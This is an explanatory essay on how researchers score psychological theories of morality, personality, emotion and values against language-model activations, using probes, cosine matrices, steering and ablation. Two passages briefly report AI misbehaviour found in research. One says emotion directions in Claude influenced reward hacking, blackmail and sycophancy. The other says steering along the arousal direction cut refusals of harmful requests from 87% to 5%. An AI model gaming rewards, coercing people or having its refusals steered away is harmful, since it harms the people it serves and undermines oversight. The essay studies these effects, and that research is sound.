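# What it shows when a language model's internals fit one social science theory better than another

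## Social science theories, model activations and measures of fit

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. As it processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record these activations and use them to measure how close together concepts lie inside the model. Psychologists have theories about how concepts group together for people, including theories about moral concerns, personality traits and emotions. These theories often disagree, and a model's activations sometimes match one better than its rival, but it is not obvious what such a match is evidence for.

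Theories of morality classify fairness differently. Moral foundations theory, a widely used account of moral judgment, groups fairness with care because both protect individuals, and puts respect for authority in a different group. A rival account, morality as cooperation, starts from game theory and treats both fairness and deference to authority as ways of settling conflicts over resources. It has no separate category for care in general. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) measured how far apart such concepts lie in 14 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and inspect), ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other seven were versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions. In 12 of the 14, fairness was closer to authority than to care.

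On that one point the activations look more like the cooperation scheme. A psychologist might count this as weak evidence for the scheme, but it may only reflect the 14 language models, the web pages they learned from, or the short scenarios used in the measurement. Yu and colleagues attribute the resemblance to training that rewards compliance, and they do not treat it as evidence for or against moral foundations theory as a theory of people.

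### The rival theories

According to moral foundations theory, moral judgment rests on five distinct concerns, each with its own evolutionary background: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Less Is Moral* (2026) describes a later extension that added liberty. In the theory, care, fairness and, where researchers include it, liberty are individualizing foundations, which protect people as individuals. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are binding foundations, which hold groups together.

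Harm-based, or dyadic, morality uses a single template for moral judgment, while moral foundations theory uses five or six concerns. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2018) argue that people judge an act immoral to the extent that they see an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable patient. This harm is a matter of perception, so it can include damage to a soul or a nation. Schein and Gray accept that people moralize loyalty and purity, but they deny that each foundation has its own mental mechanism. They see the foundations as names for kinds of values, much as genres are names for kinds of music.

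Morality as cooperation derives its categories from the problems that cooperation has to solve. Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019), in *Mapping morality with a compass*, list seven: family values, group loyalty, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property rights. Some of these have near equivalents among the moral foundations (deference and authority, for instance), but family, heroism and property have none. The paper also separates reciprocity from fairness, which moral foundations theory joins, and predicts that care and purity will not be coherent domains. It expects the seven domains to vary independently, which makes the fairness example weaker than it first looked. Fairness and deference share an origin in conflict resolution, but the theory doesn't predict that people who value one will value the other, let alone that the two will be close together in a language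 model. Researchers therefore have to make choices when they turn a theory's list of categories into a prediction about distances.

Personality research also has competing theories. The Big Five are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They came out of decades of work on lists of trait words, based on the lexical hypothesis, the claim that the personality differences that matter to people become encoded in their language. HEXACO is a six-factor alternative. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) describes its extra factor, honesty-humility, as separating sincere, fair and modest people from manipulative and arrogant ones. A third account has only two axes, warmth and competence, and grew out of research on how people form impressions of others. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit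 Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, trace it to a 1968 study in which judgments of similarity between trait words yielded one social and one intellectual good–bad axis. They also point out that the Big Five and the two axes address different levels of organization, so a model could match both without contradiction.

*Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) describes two families of emotion theory. On the basic-emotions view, associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman, emotions are distinct kinds: anger, surprise, disgust, enjoyment, fear and sadness. On the dimensional view, they are points in a continuous space. The best-known version is James Russell's circumplex, which arranges emotions around a circle with two axes, valence (pleasant to unpleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Anger and fear, for example, are separate kinds on the basic-emotions view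 but close neighbours on the circumplex, since both are unpleasant and high in arousal.

### From activations to a similarity matrix

Researchers test each of these theories on a model in much the same way. They first choose items that express each concept, usually sentences or short stories, and something to contrast them with. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used 40 pairs of sentences for each of the six foundations. One sentence in each pair carried the moral content, and the other was a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used 205,200 short stories written by the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, each depicting one of 171 emotions.

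The researchers then run the model on each item and record its activations. In the smallest model in Reblitz-Richardson's study, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, each layer produces a list of 2,048 numbers for every word or word fragment. To get one list per item, some researchers average the lists across the whole text, and others keep only the list for the last word or fragment.

From these lists they obtain a direction for each concept: a line in the space of activations along which the concept varies. There are two common ways to find one. The first is to train a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until the probe separates loyalty sentences, say, from their neutral twins, and the list of weights is then the direction. The other way needs no training.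 Researchers average the activations over the items that express the concept, average them over the contrast items, and subtract:

v = mean(concept items) − mean(contrast items)

In both cases they usually rescale the result to length 1, so that only its orientation counts.

Reblitz-Richardson tried both methods on the same sentences and found that a foundation's probe direction and its difference-of-means direction had a cosine of about 0.7, where 1 would mean identical. The difference of means also kept more of what all six foundations share. At the model's first layer, the average cosine between foundations was 0.41 with difference of means and 0.22 with probes. Sampling noise also affects the results, since each probe fitted 2,049 adjustable numbers to only 64 sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson redrew the training pairs 200 times, the directions were reasonably stable in the middle and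 late layers and less so in the early ones.

The cosine is the standard measure of how close two directions are. For directions u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries and |u| is the length of u. It equals 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions drawn at random are almost always close to perpendicular, so values that look small can mean something. The six moral directions had an average cosine of about 0.26 in the middle layers of Reblitz-Richardson's smallest model. Six non-moral concepts, such as tense and grammaticality, averaged 0.013 under the same procedure.

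The cosines for every pair of concepts form a similarity matrix, a table of how close each concept is to every other. Some researchers fill the table with distances instead, as Yu and colleagues did for their fairness result. They projected the activations of Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation onto the concept directions, then measured how far apart the scores for different foundations were. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the distance was 0.07 between loyalty and authority and 0.82 between sanctity and authority.

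### Scoring a theory against the matrix

The last step is to compare the measured matrix with a second one. The second matrix may come from data on people or from a theory, in which case it has high values wherever the theory groups two concepts together. Fit is how closely the measured similarities match the ones a theory predicts.

The general method, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience. It can compare two systems that have no parts in common. Nobody can say which of a model's 3,584 numbers corresponds to which human judgment, but a table of similarities among the same traits can be made for each system, and the two tables can be correlated. Geng and colleagues built their human table from about 77 million ratings that volunteers had given to fictional characters. Two trait scales count as similar in it if characters who score high on one tend to score high on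 the other. The model's table came from the activations of a single instruction-trained model with 7 billion parameters while it played characters with contrasting traits. The 385 trait scales form 73,920 pairs, and over those pairs the two tables correlated at 0.765.

An ordinary significance test would be wrong for the correlation of 0.765, because each trait appears in 384 pairs and the pairs are therefore not independent. The Mantel test accounts for this by randomly reassigning the trait labels of one table, moving every row together with its column, and recomputing the correlation many times. Geng and colleagues' shuffled correlations centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.0037, so chance is not a serious explanation of the observed correlation.

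To test theories that posit axes, researchers find the lines along which the concept directions differ most, known as principal components, and check whether a concept's position on them tracks human ratings. In a base model of 27 billion parameters, Hollowell found that the first component accounted for 26.7% of the variation among emotions and the second for 13.4%. The valence axis correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The correlation for arousal was 0.67, but the result held only with all 171 emotions and only in late layers, and Hollowell does not count it as a replication of the earlier study on Claude. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares whole two-dimensional maps of emotions with human valence and arousal ratings. The match was significant in 36 of 42 layers of one open-weight model with 9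 billion parameters and in 17 of 32 layers of another with 7 billion. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), the emotions fall in a circle much like Russell's, but the axes were fitted to the model's own ratings of 27 emotion words, so the comparison is not independent of the model. A related measure, the brain score, is how well a model's activations predict brain recordings from people who read or hear the same material.

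A small invented case shows what a contest between two theories looks like. Suppose four concepts, A to D, have these cosines:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | | | 0.5 |

Theory 1 groups A with B and C with D. Theory 2 groups A with C and B with D. A simple score for each theory is the average cosine within its groups minus the average cosine between them. For theory 1, the within-group average is 0.5 and the four between-group cosines (0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1) average 0.2, so the score is 0.3. For theory 2, the within-group average is 0.3 and the between-group cosines (0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1) also average 0.3, so the score is 0. Correlating the measured cosines with each theory's predicted matrix of ones and zeros gives the same ranking, with correlations of 0.87 for theory 1 and 0 for theory 2.

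Theory 1 fits clearly better, but the activations also contain a weaker version of the pattern theory 2 predicts. A is three times as similar to C as it is to D, and B is more similar to D than to C by the same margin. Theory 2 still scores zero because the strong AB and CD cosines count against it. Without those two pairs, the cosines within its groups exceed those between them by 0.2. A score that only ranks the theories hides this weaker pattern.

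A theory that covers only a few concepts can also fit well by chance. Four concepts can be paired off in only three ways, so a theory picked blindly has a one-in-three chance of naming the best pairing. Real studies have the same limit. Six moral foundations can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, so even if the individualizing and binding groups fit perfectly, the probability of that result by chance would be no lower than 0.10, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges. The actual result was far from perfect. In the matrix for the eighth of the smallest model's 16 layers, the cosines average 0.265 within the two predicted groups and 0.26 between them.

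### Steering

All of the above only reads activations. Steering changes them. While the model runs, researchers add a multiple of a direction to its activations at some layer,

h′ = h + αv

where h is the original list of numbers, v is the direction and α sets the strength and the sign of the push. They then look at whether the output shifts. Yu and colleagues steered their 14 models along each of five foundation directions while the models rated items from a moral foundations questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations, the ratings for a foundation rose roughly in proportion to α.

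A probe can pick up information that plays no part in what the model writes. Reblitz-Richardson makes this point about probe directions, and Geng and colleagues make it about their own matching tables. Steering partly addresses this problem, but it mostly tests directions one at a time. If pushing along the fairness direction changes answers about fairness, that direction has some effect on the output, but we still don't know whether fairness belongs with care or with authority.

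### Decodable, arranged as predicted, better than a rival

Papers in this area often slide between three findings that need different evidence.

The weakest is that a concept is decodable, meaning that a probe can read it from activations on examples outside its training set. This is easy to achieve. In Reblitz-Richardson's smallest model, probes for all six moral foundations reached 100% accuracy at some layer (on 16 test sentences each, so the true figure could be a good deal lower), and so did probes for tense, grammaticality and the other non-moral controls. Decodability puts almost no constraint on how concepts are arranged. The four concepts in the invented case could all be perfectly decodable with their cosines shuffled in any order. A decodable concept also need not be important to how the model organizes its activations. When Reblitz-Richardson let an algorithm group the moral sentences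 by their activations in a 7-billion-parameter model, without showing it the labels, the groups barely overlapped with the foundations, with agreement peaking at 0.032 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Reichman and colleagues have a similar worry about emotion research, which has long shown that models can classify feelings but has revealed little about how they represent them.

Showing that a model arranges concepts as a theory predicts is a stronger finding than showing that the concepts can be decoded. In the personality study, Geng and colleagues' figure of 0.765 measures arrangement, with human impressions as the standard. The moral foundations are highly decodable, but neither moral study finds the individualizing and binding groups, and the two studies find different arrangements instead. Care pairs with sanctity at 10 of 16 layers in Reblitz-Richardson's smallest model, whereas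 in most of Yu and colleagues' models care and sanctity each stand apart, with fairness, loyalty and authority close together in the middle. Yu and colleagues also cite questionnaire research in which the relations among the foundations vary from society to society, so a model without the theory's two groups might still resemble some human population.

Neither finding shows that one theory's arrangement matches better than a rival's. Showing that requires a predicted matrix from each theory over the same concepts, with both matrices scored against the same activations. Papers make this comparison less often than their language suggests. Hollowell's emotion directions line up along valence, as the circumplex requires, but they also fall into recognizable families, which a proponent of basic emotions could cite as support (although about a third of the assignments change from one run of the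 clustering to the next). Without scores for both theories, we can't tell which fits better. Similarly, a high correlation with human trait impressions does not show whether the Big Five fits better than warmth and competence. Even when one theory does score higher than another, both may fit poorly, and a third that nobody turned into a matrix might have fit better than either.

When one theory fits better than another, people interpret the result in four ways. Some take it to mean that the model organizes its processing as the theory describes. Others take it as support for the theory as an account of people, because a system trained on human writing has absorbed something of how humans think. A more skeptical interpretation is that the fit reflects the training text, where writers use certain words in similar contexts whatever goes on in their minds. The fit may also reflect how researchers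 built the test, since they chose the items, the contrasts and the score.

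## The view that a better fit describes the model

One interpretation is that a better fit is a finding about the model, whether or not the theory is true of people. If the emotions inside a model vary mainly along valence and arousal, the model is organized that way, and would be even if psychologists abandoned the circumplex theory. The theory then serves only as a compact description of the model.

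Such a description is useful because it lets us make predictions about the model. For example, the circumplex places anger and fear close together, while the theory of basic emotions doesn't. If the circumplex describes a model better, we should expect a probe for anger to misfire on frightened text more often than on sad text, and steering the model towards anger to increase fear somewhat too. If basic emotions describe it better, we shouldn't expect either. This matters to someone trying to make a chatbot less hostile, because on a circumplex layout a change to anger would also affect fear.

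Some evidence suggests that position predicts behaviour. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, models named the emotion in Reddit comments. When a model got one wrong, its activations tended to lie near the boundary between the emotion it named and the one human raters had chosen. A separate classifier, using only distances to such boundaries, told right answers from wrong ones 77.6% of the time for a model with 9 billion parameters, where always guessing "wrong" would have scored 69.4%. The gains for two other models were about 4 points each. The classifier relied on boundaries between pairs of emotions, not on the circumplex itself, but the result suggests that the layout is related to what the model outputs.

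### Four claims of increasing strength

Someone who says that a model represents emotions as people do may mean any of four things.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe reads the concept from activations on new examples |
| The model's concepts are arranged as the theory says | Measured similarities match the predicted ones better than chance and better than a rival's, and still do so with other items and at nearby layers |
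| The model uses the arrangement | Changing the activations changes the output in the pattern the theory predicts, and equally large changes in random directions do not |
| The model has the emotion or trait | An account of what having an emotion consists in, and evidence that the model meets it |

Even a good fit describes only how a model's activations are arranged. Researchers compute it from the activations at one layer, without considering what later layers do with them. Suppose, to simplify, that the rest of the model receives only Wh, the activations h multiplied by a fixed table of weights W. If Wv = 0 for some direction v, then adding any amount of v to the activations leaves the output unchanged but still alters the cosine similarities between them. Two models could therefore have the same similarity matrix at a layer even if the arrangement affects the output of only one. The same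 point holds for real later layers, which do much more than one multiplication.

A good fit is even further from showing that the model has emotions. A psychologist's spreadsheet of valence and arousal ratings fits the circumplex perfectly, yet it has no emotions. The text in these studies is also mostly about people other than the model, such as frightened characters in stories or annoyed people on Reddit, so a fear direction extracted from it shows how the model handles fear as a subject. Some researchers use a weaker notion, "functional emotions", roughly meaning internal states that affect behaviour in some of the ways emotions do. Saying that a model has functional emotions is largely a claim about how it uses those states, which needs evidence from interventions. Similarly, a good fit to trait words doesn't show that a model has a personality.

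### Emotion layouts in Claude and Gemma

The most extensive study of emotion layouts is *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic. It studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose parameters are not public. According to Hollowell, Claude wrote 12 stories for each combination of 100 topics and 171 emotions, and the researchers subtracted the mean activation over all the stories from the mean for each emotion. They also removed the directions along which emotionally neutral dialogues varied most. The first two principal components then accounted for about 27% and 14% of the variation. For 45 emotions that people had rated in a 1977 study, positions on those components correlated at 0.81 with pleasantness and 0.66 with arousal. The team also steered Claude, and according to *Latent Structure of Affective Representations*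 the emotion directions influenced reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task), blackmail and sycophancy.

Hollowell repeated the Claude study on a base version of Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, keeping every setting the study had disclosed. The valence correlation was 0.72, lower than Claude's, but with only 45 rated emotions its 95% interval runs from 0.54 to 0.85, so the two models may not differ. Because this version of Gemma had not been trained as an assistant, the result shows that a layout of this kind doesn't require such training. Gemma was processing stories Claude had written, however, so the layout is of emotions as Claude writes them in fiction.

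The result for arousal was less stable. When Hollowell repeated the analysis on random sets of 27 emotions instead of all 171, arousal moved off the second component in two sets out of three. The shorter list probably explains why *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, which used 27 emotions, found no single component that correlated with arousal above 0.54. A psychologist could easily mistake this effect of list length for a disagreement between models.

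The word list, which Hollowell took from the Claude study, also explains why Gemma's emotions seem to lean negative, with 93 of the 171 on the unpleasant side of the valence axis. Hollowell checked this against independent human ratings, which exist for 161 of the words. Based on the ratings alone, 101 of those 161 should have fallen on the unpleasant side, but only 88 did. The typical gap between an emotion's predicted and actual position was close to zero, and if anything slightly towards pleasant.

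Some of the layout exists before the network does any processing. A language model starts by looking up a fixed list of numbers for each word or word fragment in its embedding table. Hollowell averaged these numbers over the same stories, without running any of the layers. The valence correlation was already 0.48, and "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine of 0.96. The arousal correlation was only 0.18, and rose to 0.67 two-thirds of the way through the network. The embedding table is part of the model, so these results don't refute a claim about the model. But processing can be credited with only most of the arousal correlation and some of the valence correlation, because much of the rest of the layout was already in the embedding table.

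In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) then ran the same procedure on six Gemma 2 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of three sizes.

| Parameters (base models) | Variation on first component | Variation on second component | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 31.6% | 12.8% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
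| 9 billion | 29.9% | 13.9% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 27 billion | 26.7% | 13.4% | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The first component tracks valence about equally well at every model size, but it covers less of the variation in larger models. Hollowell had predicted the opposite before collecting the data. The largest model still distinguished the emotions about as well as the smallest did, so it seems to spread the differences over more directions. In the largest base model, the two components together leave out about 60% of the variation among emotions, and a theory that describes only those two does not cover it.

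The rise in arousal correlation shown in the table depends largely on which layer was read in the smallest model. Hollowell used layer 17 because two-thirds of the model's 26 layers is 17.33. At layer 18, the arousal correlation is 0.66, which would remove nearly all of the increase. Instruction tuning raised valence correlations slightly at every size and lowered arousal correlations slightly, but neither change met the thresholds Hollowell had set in advance.

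All six models arrange the emotions in nearly the same way, but some of this similarity may come from the stories they read rather than from a shared internal structure. Hollowell fitted a rotation between the smallest and largest base models using four-fifths of the emotions, and the rotation placed every remaining emotion nearest to its counterpart. In a harder version of the test, the two models read stories on different topics, and word counts from the stories alone matched emotions as well as the models did (about 88% correct).

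### Circles and curves

These results concern the circumplex's two axes, not its circle. In January 2026, Yamauchi and Aizawa wrote in *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* that, to their knowledge, nobody had constructed a circular structure for emotions in a standard language model. They then built one by adding a small trainable component to existing models and training it so that the cosine between two emotions matched the angle between them on a circle of 12 emotions.

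In a model with 3 billion parameters, the correlation between measured distances and distances on the circle was 0.73 after circular training, against 0.36 after ordinary training that simply pushes different emotions apart. But the texts clustered less cleanly by emotion, scoring 0.58 after circular training and 0.73 after ordinary training, where 1 is perfect. This is because twelve emotions spaced evenly around a circle are only 30 degrees from their neighbours, while in a space with many dimensions all 12 can be at right angles to one another. Training that rewards fine distinctions between emotions therefore works against a circle, and we should be a little surprised if a model forms one without being trained to.

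Three months later, *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* reported a circular arrangement of emotions in three instruction-tuned models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, without any training towards a circle. The paper measures circularity by fitting a circle to the emotions and dividing their average distance from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. A Llama model scored 4.1, and the smaller and larger of two Qwen models scored 3.1 and 2.8. Points scattered evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.8, so the emotions form something like a ring in the Llama model but are no more ring-like than a disc in the larger Qwen model. The paper also refitted its axes to human ratings, which partly answers the worry that they depended on the models' own ratings. The valence axis hardly moved (its cosine with the original was above 0.90 at every layer), while the arousal axis moved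 more (above 0.65).

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations* found a different shape, a V with neutral text at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. Strong feelings of either kind tend to be more arousing than mild ones, and some psychologists now prefer this layout to the circle. The V appeared in models of 7 and 9 billion parameters and again in an instruction-tuned model of 70 billion, where the match with human ratings was significant in 34 of 80 layers. The curvature was modest, and allowing for it clearly improved the map only when the researchers placed the emotions on a single line.

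A ring and a V are different predictions, because the lower part of a ring has room for pleasant calm on one side and listless gloom on the other, while a V leaves both places empty. Yet both papers used the same collection of labelled Reddit comments, and both report agreement with psychology, which is possible because psychologists have proposed both shapes. Later work has only partly overtaken the January statement. It found planes inside ordinary models where emotions lie roughly as Russell drew them, but it did not find a circle that accounts for the whole layout.

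### The circumplex against basic emotions

None of these studies of activations, including Hollowell's, compares how well the circumplex and basic emotion theory fit. A match with valence and arousal is little evidence against basic emotions, since people who think fear and joy are separate kinds also think fear is unpleasant and joy is not. The closest pairs in Hollowell's data don't favor either theory, because both predict that "afraid" and "scared" will be nearly identical.

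Pairs such as "furious" and "terrified" are more useful, because the theories disagree about them. Hollowell's procedure sorts the 171 emotions into ten families. Hollowell reports that, on average, about 95% of an anger word's ten nearest neighbours are in the anger family. For fear the figure is about 89%. If only valence and arousal organized the space, we might expect anger and fear to mix more than that, so the result mildly supports basic emotions. A defender of dimensions could reply that anger and fear differ on a third dimension, dominance, or the sense of being in control. The 1977 ratings include dominance, and Gemma's third component accounts for 11.6% of the variation, but Hollowell leaves comparing the two for later work.

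In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present maps of English and Chinese emotion words that show both clusters and gradients of valence and arousal. But they gave the emotion labels to the algorithm that drew the maps, so some clustering by emotion was bound to appear, and the maps can't settle the matter.

The closest study to a direct comparison uses models' answers instead of their activations. In *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, Du, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed two models sets of three emotional videos, or captions for them, and asked which was the odd one out. From millions of answers, they derived 30 components for each model and compared these with human ratings of the same videos on 34 emotion categories and 14 dimensions. The components followed the categories more than the dimensions, but 15 of the text model's 30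 and 13 of the video model's mixed the two. Du and colleagues think this reconciles the theories. However, the comparison was tilted a bit toward categories, because each component could resemble any of 34 categories but only 14 dimensions.

In *Too Categorical to be Human*, from Pennsylvania State University, eight models and 72 participants rated 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions on 17 scales, such as how pleasant the situation was or how much effort it took. The models' ratings arranged the emotions in a broadly similar way to people's, but were more uniform within each emotion and put different emotions further apart. So a model can have the right dimensions and still separate emotions too sharply. The scenarios named the emotion ("and you felt...", followed by the word), which may have encouraged ratings by category, though people saw the same wording.

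Directly comparing the two theories would not be hard. The 171 emotions form 14,535 pairs. One matrix would predict each pair's similarity from human ratings of valence and arousal, and another would assign a one if both words belong to the same basic kind of emotion and a zero otherwise. Researchers could then measure how much each matrix explains after controlling for the other. Hollowell has released the emotion directions, so they would not need to run the model again. Until someone makes this comparison, the emotion literature supports the claim that the circumplex fits much more strongly than the claim that it fits better than basic kinds do.

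### From layout to behaviour

Using a model's answers as evidence about its internals assumes that the two correspond. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) measured how closely they do, using 5,000 common nouns and eight instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. In the forced-choice task, a model picked the two words most closely related to a noun from 16 candidates. In the free-association task, it produced five associations for the noun. The researchers built a similarity matrix from each set of answers and correlated it with the matrix from the same model's activations. The average correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association.

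So answers carry only a little information about the layout, and how much depends on the task. The activations of the other seven models were a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.74. When Schiekiera and colleagues predicted similarities for held-out words, adding the model's own answers to the predictions from the other models and two older language tools raised the explained variation only from 56.9% to 58.7%. Most of what they measured is common to language models in general, and a fit may describe that common part without revealing much about any particular model. The study covers nouns, not emotions, and its authors stress that it is correlational.

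This leaves the main objection to the view, which is that the model may never use the structure that researchers find in it. If so, a better fit describes something that is in the model but doesn't affect what the model does.

The usual reply is steering, which tests whether later layers respond to a direction. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* has the most detailed results. On 130 emotionally neutral prompts, the strongest pushes along the valence axis raised the text's rated pleasantness by 0.75 or lowered it by 0.73 on a five-point scale. Steering also changed behaviour that isn't obviously emotional. Lowering arousal raised the refusal rate from 20% to 86% on requests that look risky but are harmless, and raising arousal cut refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5%.

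Random directions are the essential control. Almost any large enough push will disturb a model's text, and disturbed text may well get a different emotional rating or contain fewer refusals. Without random pushes of the same size, we can't tell whether the emotion or moral direction mattered or only the size of the push. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* tested nine random directions and found no systematic effect on refusal. This is odd because some of the nine lay in the valence–arousal plane itself, where most directions contain a fair amount of arousal and should have affected refusal, unless opposite effects cancelled out.

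Even a well-controlled effect may not mean what the theory suggests. The paper's explanation is that words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "can't", lie in a particular region of the plane, so a push towards that region makes them more likely. If so, the model uses the direction, but as information about vocabulary. Learned interventions are also hard to interpret. Reichman and colleagues trained a module to change the emotion a model assigns to a sentence while keeping the sentence's meaning. The module's success shows that such a change is possible, but training may have found a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

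Ablation comes closer to testing normal use, because it takes something away instead of adding it. Researchers remove the part of the activations that lies along a direction v of length 1,

h′ = h − (h · v)v

and see whether the model gets worse at anything. If it can no longer write frightened dialogue but still does arithmetic, it was relying on that direction for fear. This also needs random directions for comparison. And a null result is weak evidence of disuse, since the model may carry the same information along other directions as well. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* takes a related approach and looks for the components that produce emotional expression. Its input texts contain no emotion words, so that differences in activations can't come from the wording of the input.

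Researchers could test the arrangement, and not just single directions, by pushing towards each emotion in turn, recording how much every other emotion rises or falls in the output, and comparing that table of side effects with the one each theory predicts. The steering results provide a small part of such a table. Pushing valence towards pleasant raised arousal by 0.49, and pushing it towards unpleasant raised arousal by 0.22. A V-shaped layout would produce this pattern, which would not appear if the axes were independent. However, the pattern may come from the scoring, because the program that scored the text had learned from human ratings, and human raters also tend to find strongly pleasant or unpleasant language more arousing. Nobody has a table of this kind yet for Gemma's 171 emotion directions, and Hollowell lists both steering and ablation among the experiments still to do.

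## The view that a better fit supports the theory

Many researchers want a good fit to tell them about people as well as about the model. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People's psychology affects what they write.
2. A language model picks up regularities in that writing without anyone telling it the theory.
3. Those regularities are more likely to have the structure the theory predicts if the theory is true of people than if it is false.
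4. So finding that structure in a model is some evidence for the theory, and finding it more clearly than a rival's structure is some evidence for it over the rival.

The first premise is hard to deny. Lonely people write about loneliness, and novelists who call a character cruel rarely call him generous in the next sentence. Lin (2025) argues in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* that text contains patterns linking how people express themselves to their social roles and states of mind, and that a model can reproduce these patterns without having a mind. Lin also warns that the text mostly reflects Western, educated populations, and that models often miss the diversity of real people's answers.

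The second premise is sometimes false. The web also contains the theories themselves, in encyclopedia articles and published questionnaires, and some researchers train a model on human ratings before they test it. Whether the third premise is true depends on what the theory is about, and I think most of the argument's problems come from this premise.

### Trait words

Personality researchers used language to study people long before language models existed. If the lexical hypothesis is right, a dictionary is a rough inventory of the personality differences people care about. Psychologists therefore collected trait words, asked people to rate themselves or their acquaintances on them, and looked for words whose ratings rose and fell together. A list from 1936 has nearly 18,000 words, too many for anyone to rate, so researchers cut it to a few hundred, largely by their own judgment.

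Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, used a language model in place of human raters. They took 435 trait words from a 1996 study in which 583 people produced 899 sets of ratings. They put each word into a sentence about how friends describe someone's personality, with two blanks before the trait word. Microsoft's DeBERTa, an open model with under a billion parameters, had been trained to fill such blanks, and its activations at the blanks gave 1,024 numbers for each trait word. Two trait words count as similar if they lead the model to predict similar words for the blanks.

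Cutler and Condon then extracted principal components from the model's data and from the human ratings. They compared the two sets using a congruence coefficient, which is the cosine between the words' positions on a component in one dataset and their positions in the other. The first three components, which roughly correspond to agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness, scored 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. Cutler and Condon adopt a guideline that counts 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity, and only the first component reaches that range.

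The model and the raters agreed on the sign of the correlation for 75% of the 94,395 word pairs. Many disagreements involved human correlations too weak to distinguish from zero, and only 4.5% of all pairs had a statistically significant human correlation with the opposite sign in the model. Cutler and Condon later describe this as about 96% agreement among the significant correlations, but that figure is too high. The median human correlation was only 0.069 in size, too small to be significant with 899 ratings, so fewer than half the pairs were significant. The 4.5% therefore makes up more than 9% of the significant pairs, which limits agreement among them to about 91%.

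Neuroticism and openness did not emerge as separate components in any of the 18 models tested. Cutler and Condon point out that these two traits are also the weakest of the five in the human ratings, and conclude that the data favour three broad traits over five. It is unusual for a model's data to support one theory against a better-known rival. The absence of the two traits also mildly supports the second premise. DeBERTa's training text included Wikipedia, which describes all five traits, so a model that merely reproduced the textbook account should have produced all five.

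The study was exploratory, and Cutler and Condon tried many models and sentences before choosing these. They reported that seven of eight sentences gave much the same first three components, but that the choice of model mattered a lot, and compressed or specialized models did poorly.

### Values around a circle

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values treats values as broad goals that can support or obstruct one another. It arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Conformity, for instance, is opposite self-direction. The theory did not come from a list of words. Its questionnaire has 57 short descriptions of what matters to a person, three for each of 19 values.

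In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) ran these items through five models that turn a whole sentence into a single list of numbers, called an embedding. The best model was an open one with about 7 billion parameters. At first nearly all the embeddings resembled one another, because all 57 items are similar sentences about what someone finds important. To remove what the items share, the researchers subtracted the average of all 57 embeddings from each one.

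Across the 171 pairs of the 19 values, the model's similarities correlated at 0.74 with correlations in human answers pooled from 49 countries, accounting for 55% of the variance. The values formed a rough circle when Pellert and colleagues drew them on a flat map. After they rotated this map to match the human one as closely as possible, the two maps had congruence coefficients of 0.88 and 0.82.

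The subtraction step makes one part of this less impressive than it looks. Call the adjusted embeddings y₁ to y₅₇. They add up to zero, so

Σ yᵢ · yⱼ (over all i ≠ j) = −Σ |yᵢ|²

The right-hand side is negative, so the similarities between different items must be negative on average, whatever the items are about. Fifty-seven sentences about gardening would also seem to conflict with one another. The finding is therefore about which values oppose which, and the correlation of 0.74 measures that. For three personality questionnaires, however, Pellert and colleagues report only that the subtraction widened the range of similarities, and do not compare the result with people's answers.

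The paper's title describes the results as on par with human data. That description best fits internal consistency, or how closely related the three items for each value are, where the model averaged 0.77 and people averaged 0.70. But the three items are meant to express the same value, often in similar words, so any model sensitive to meaning should group them.

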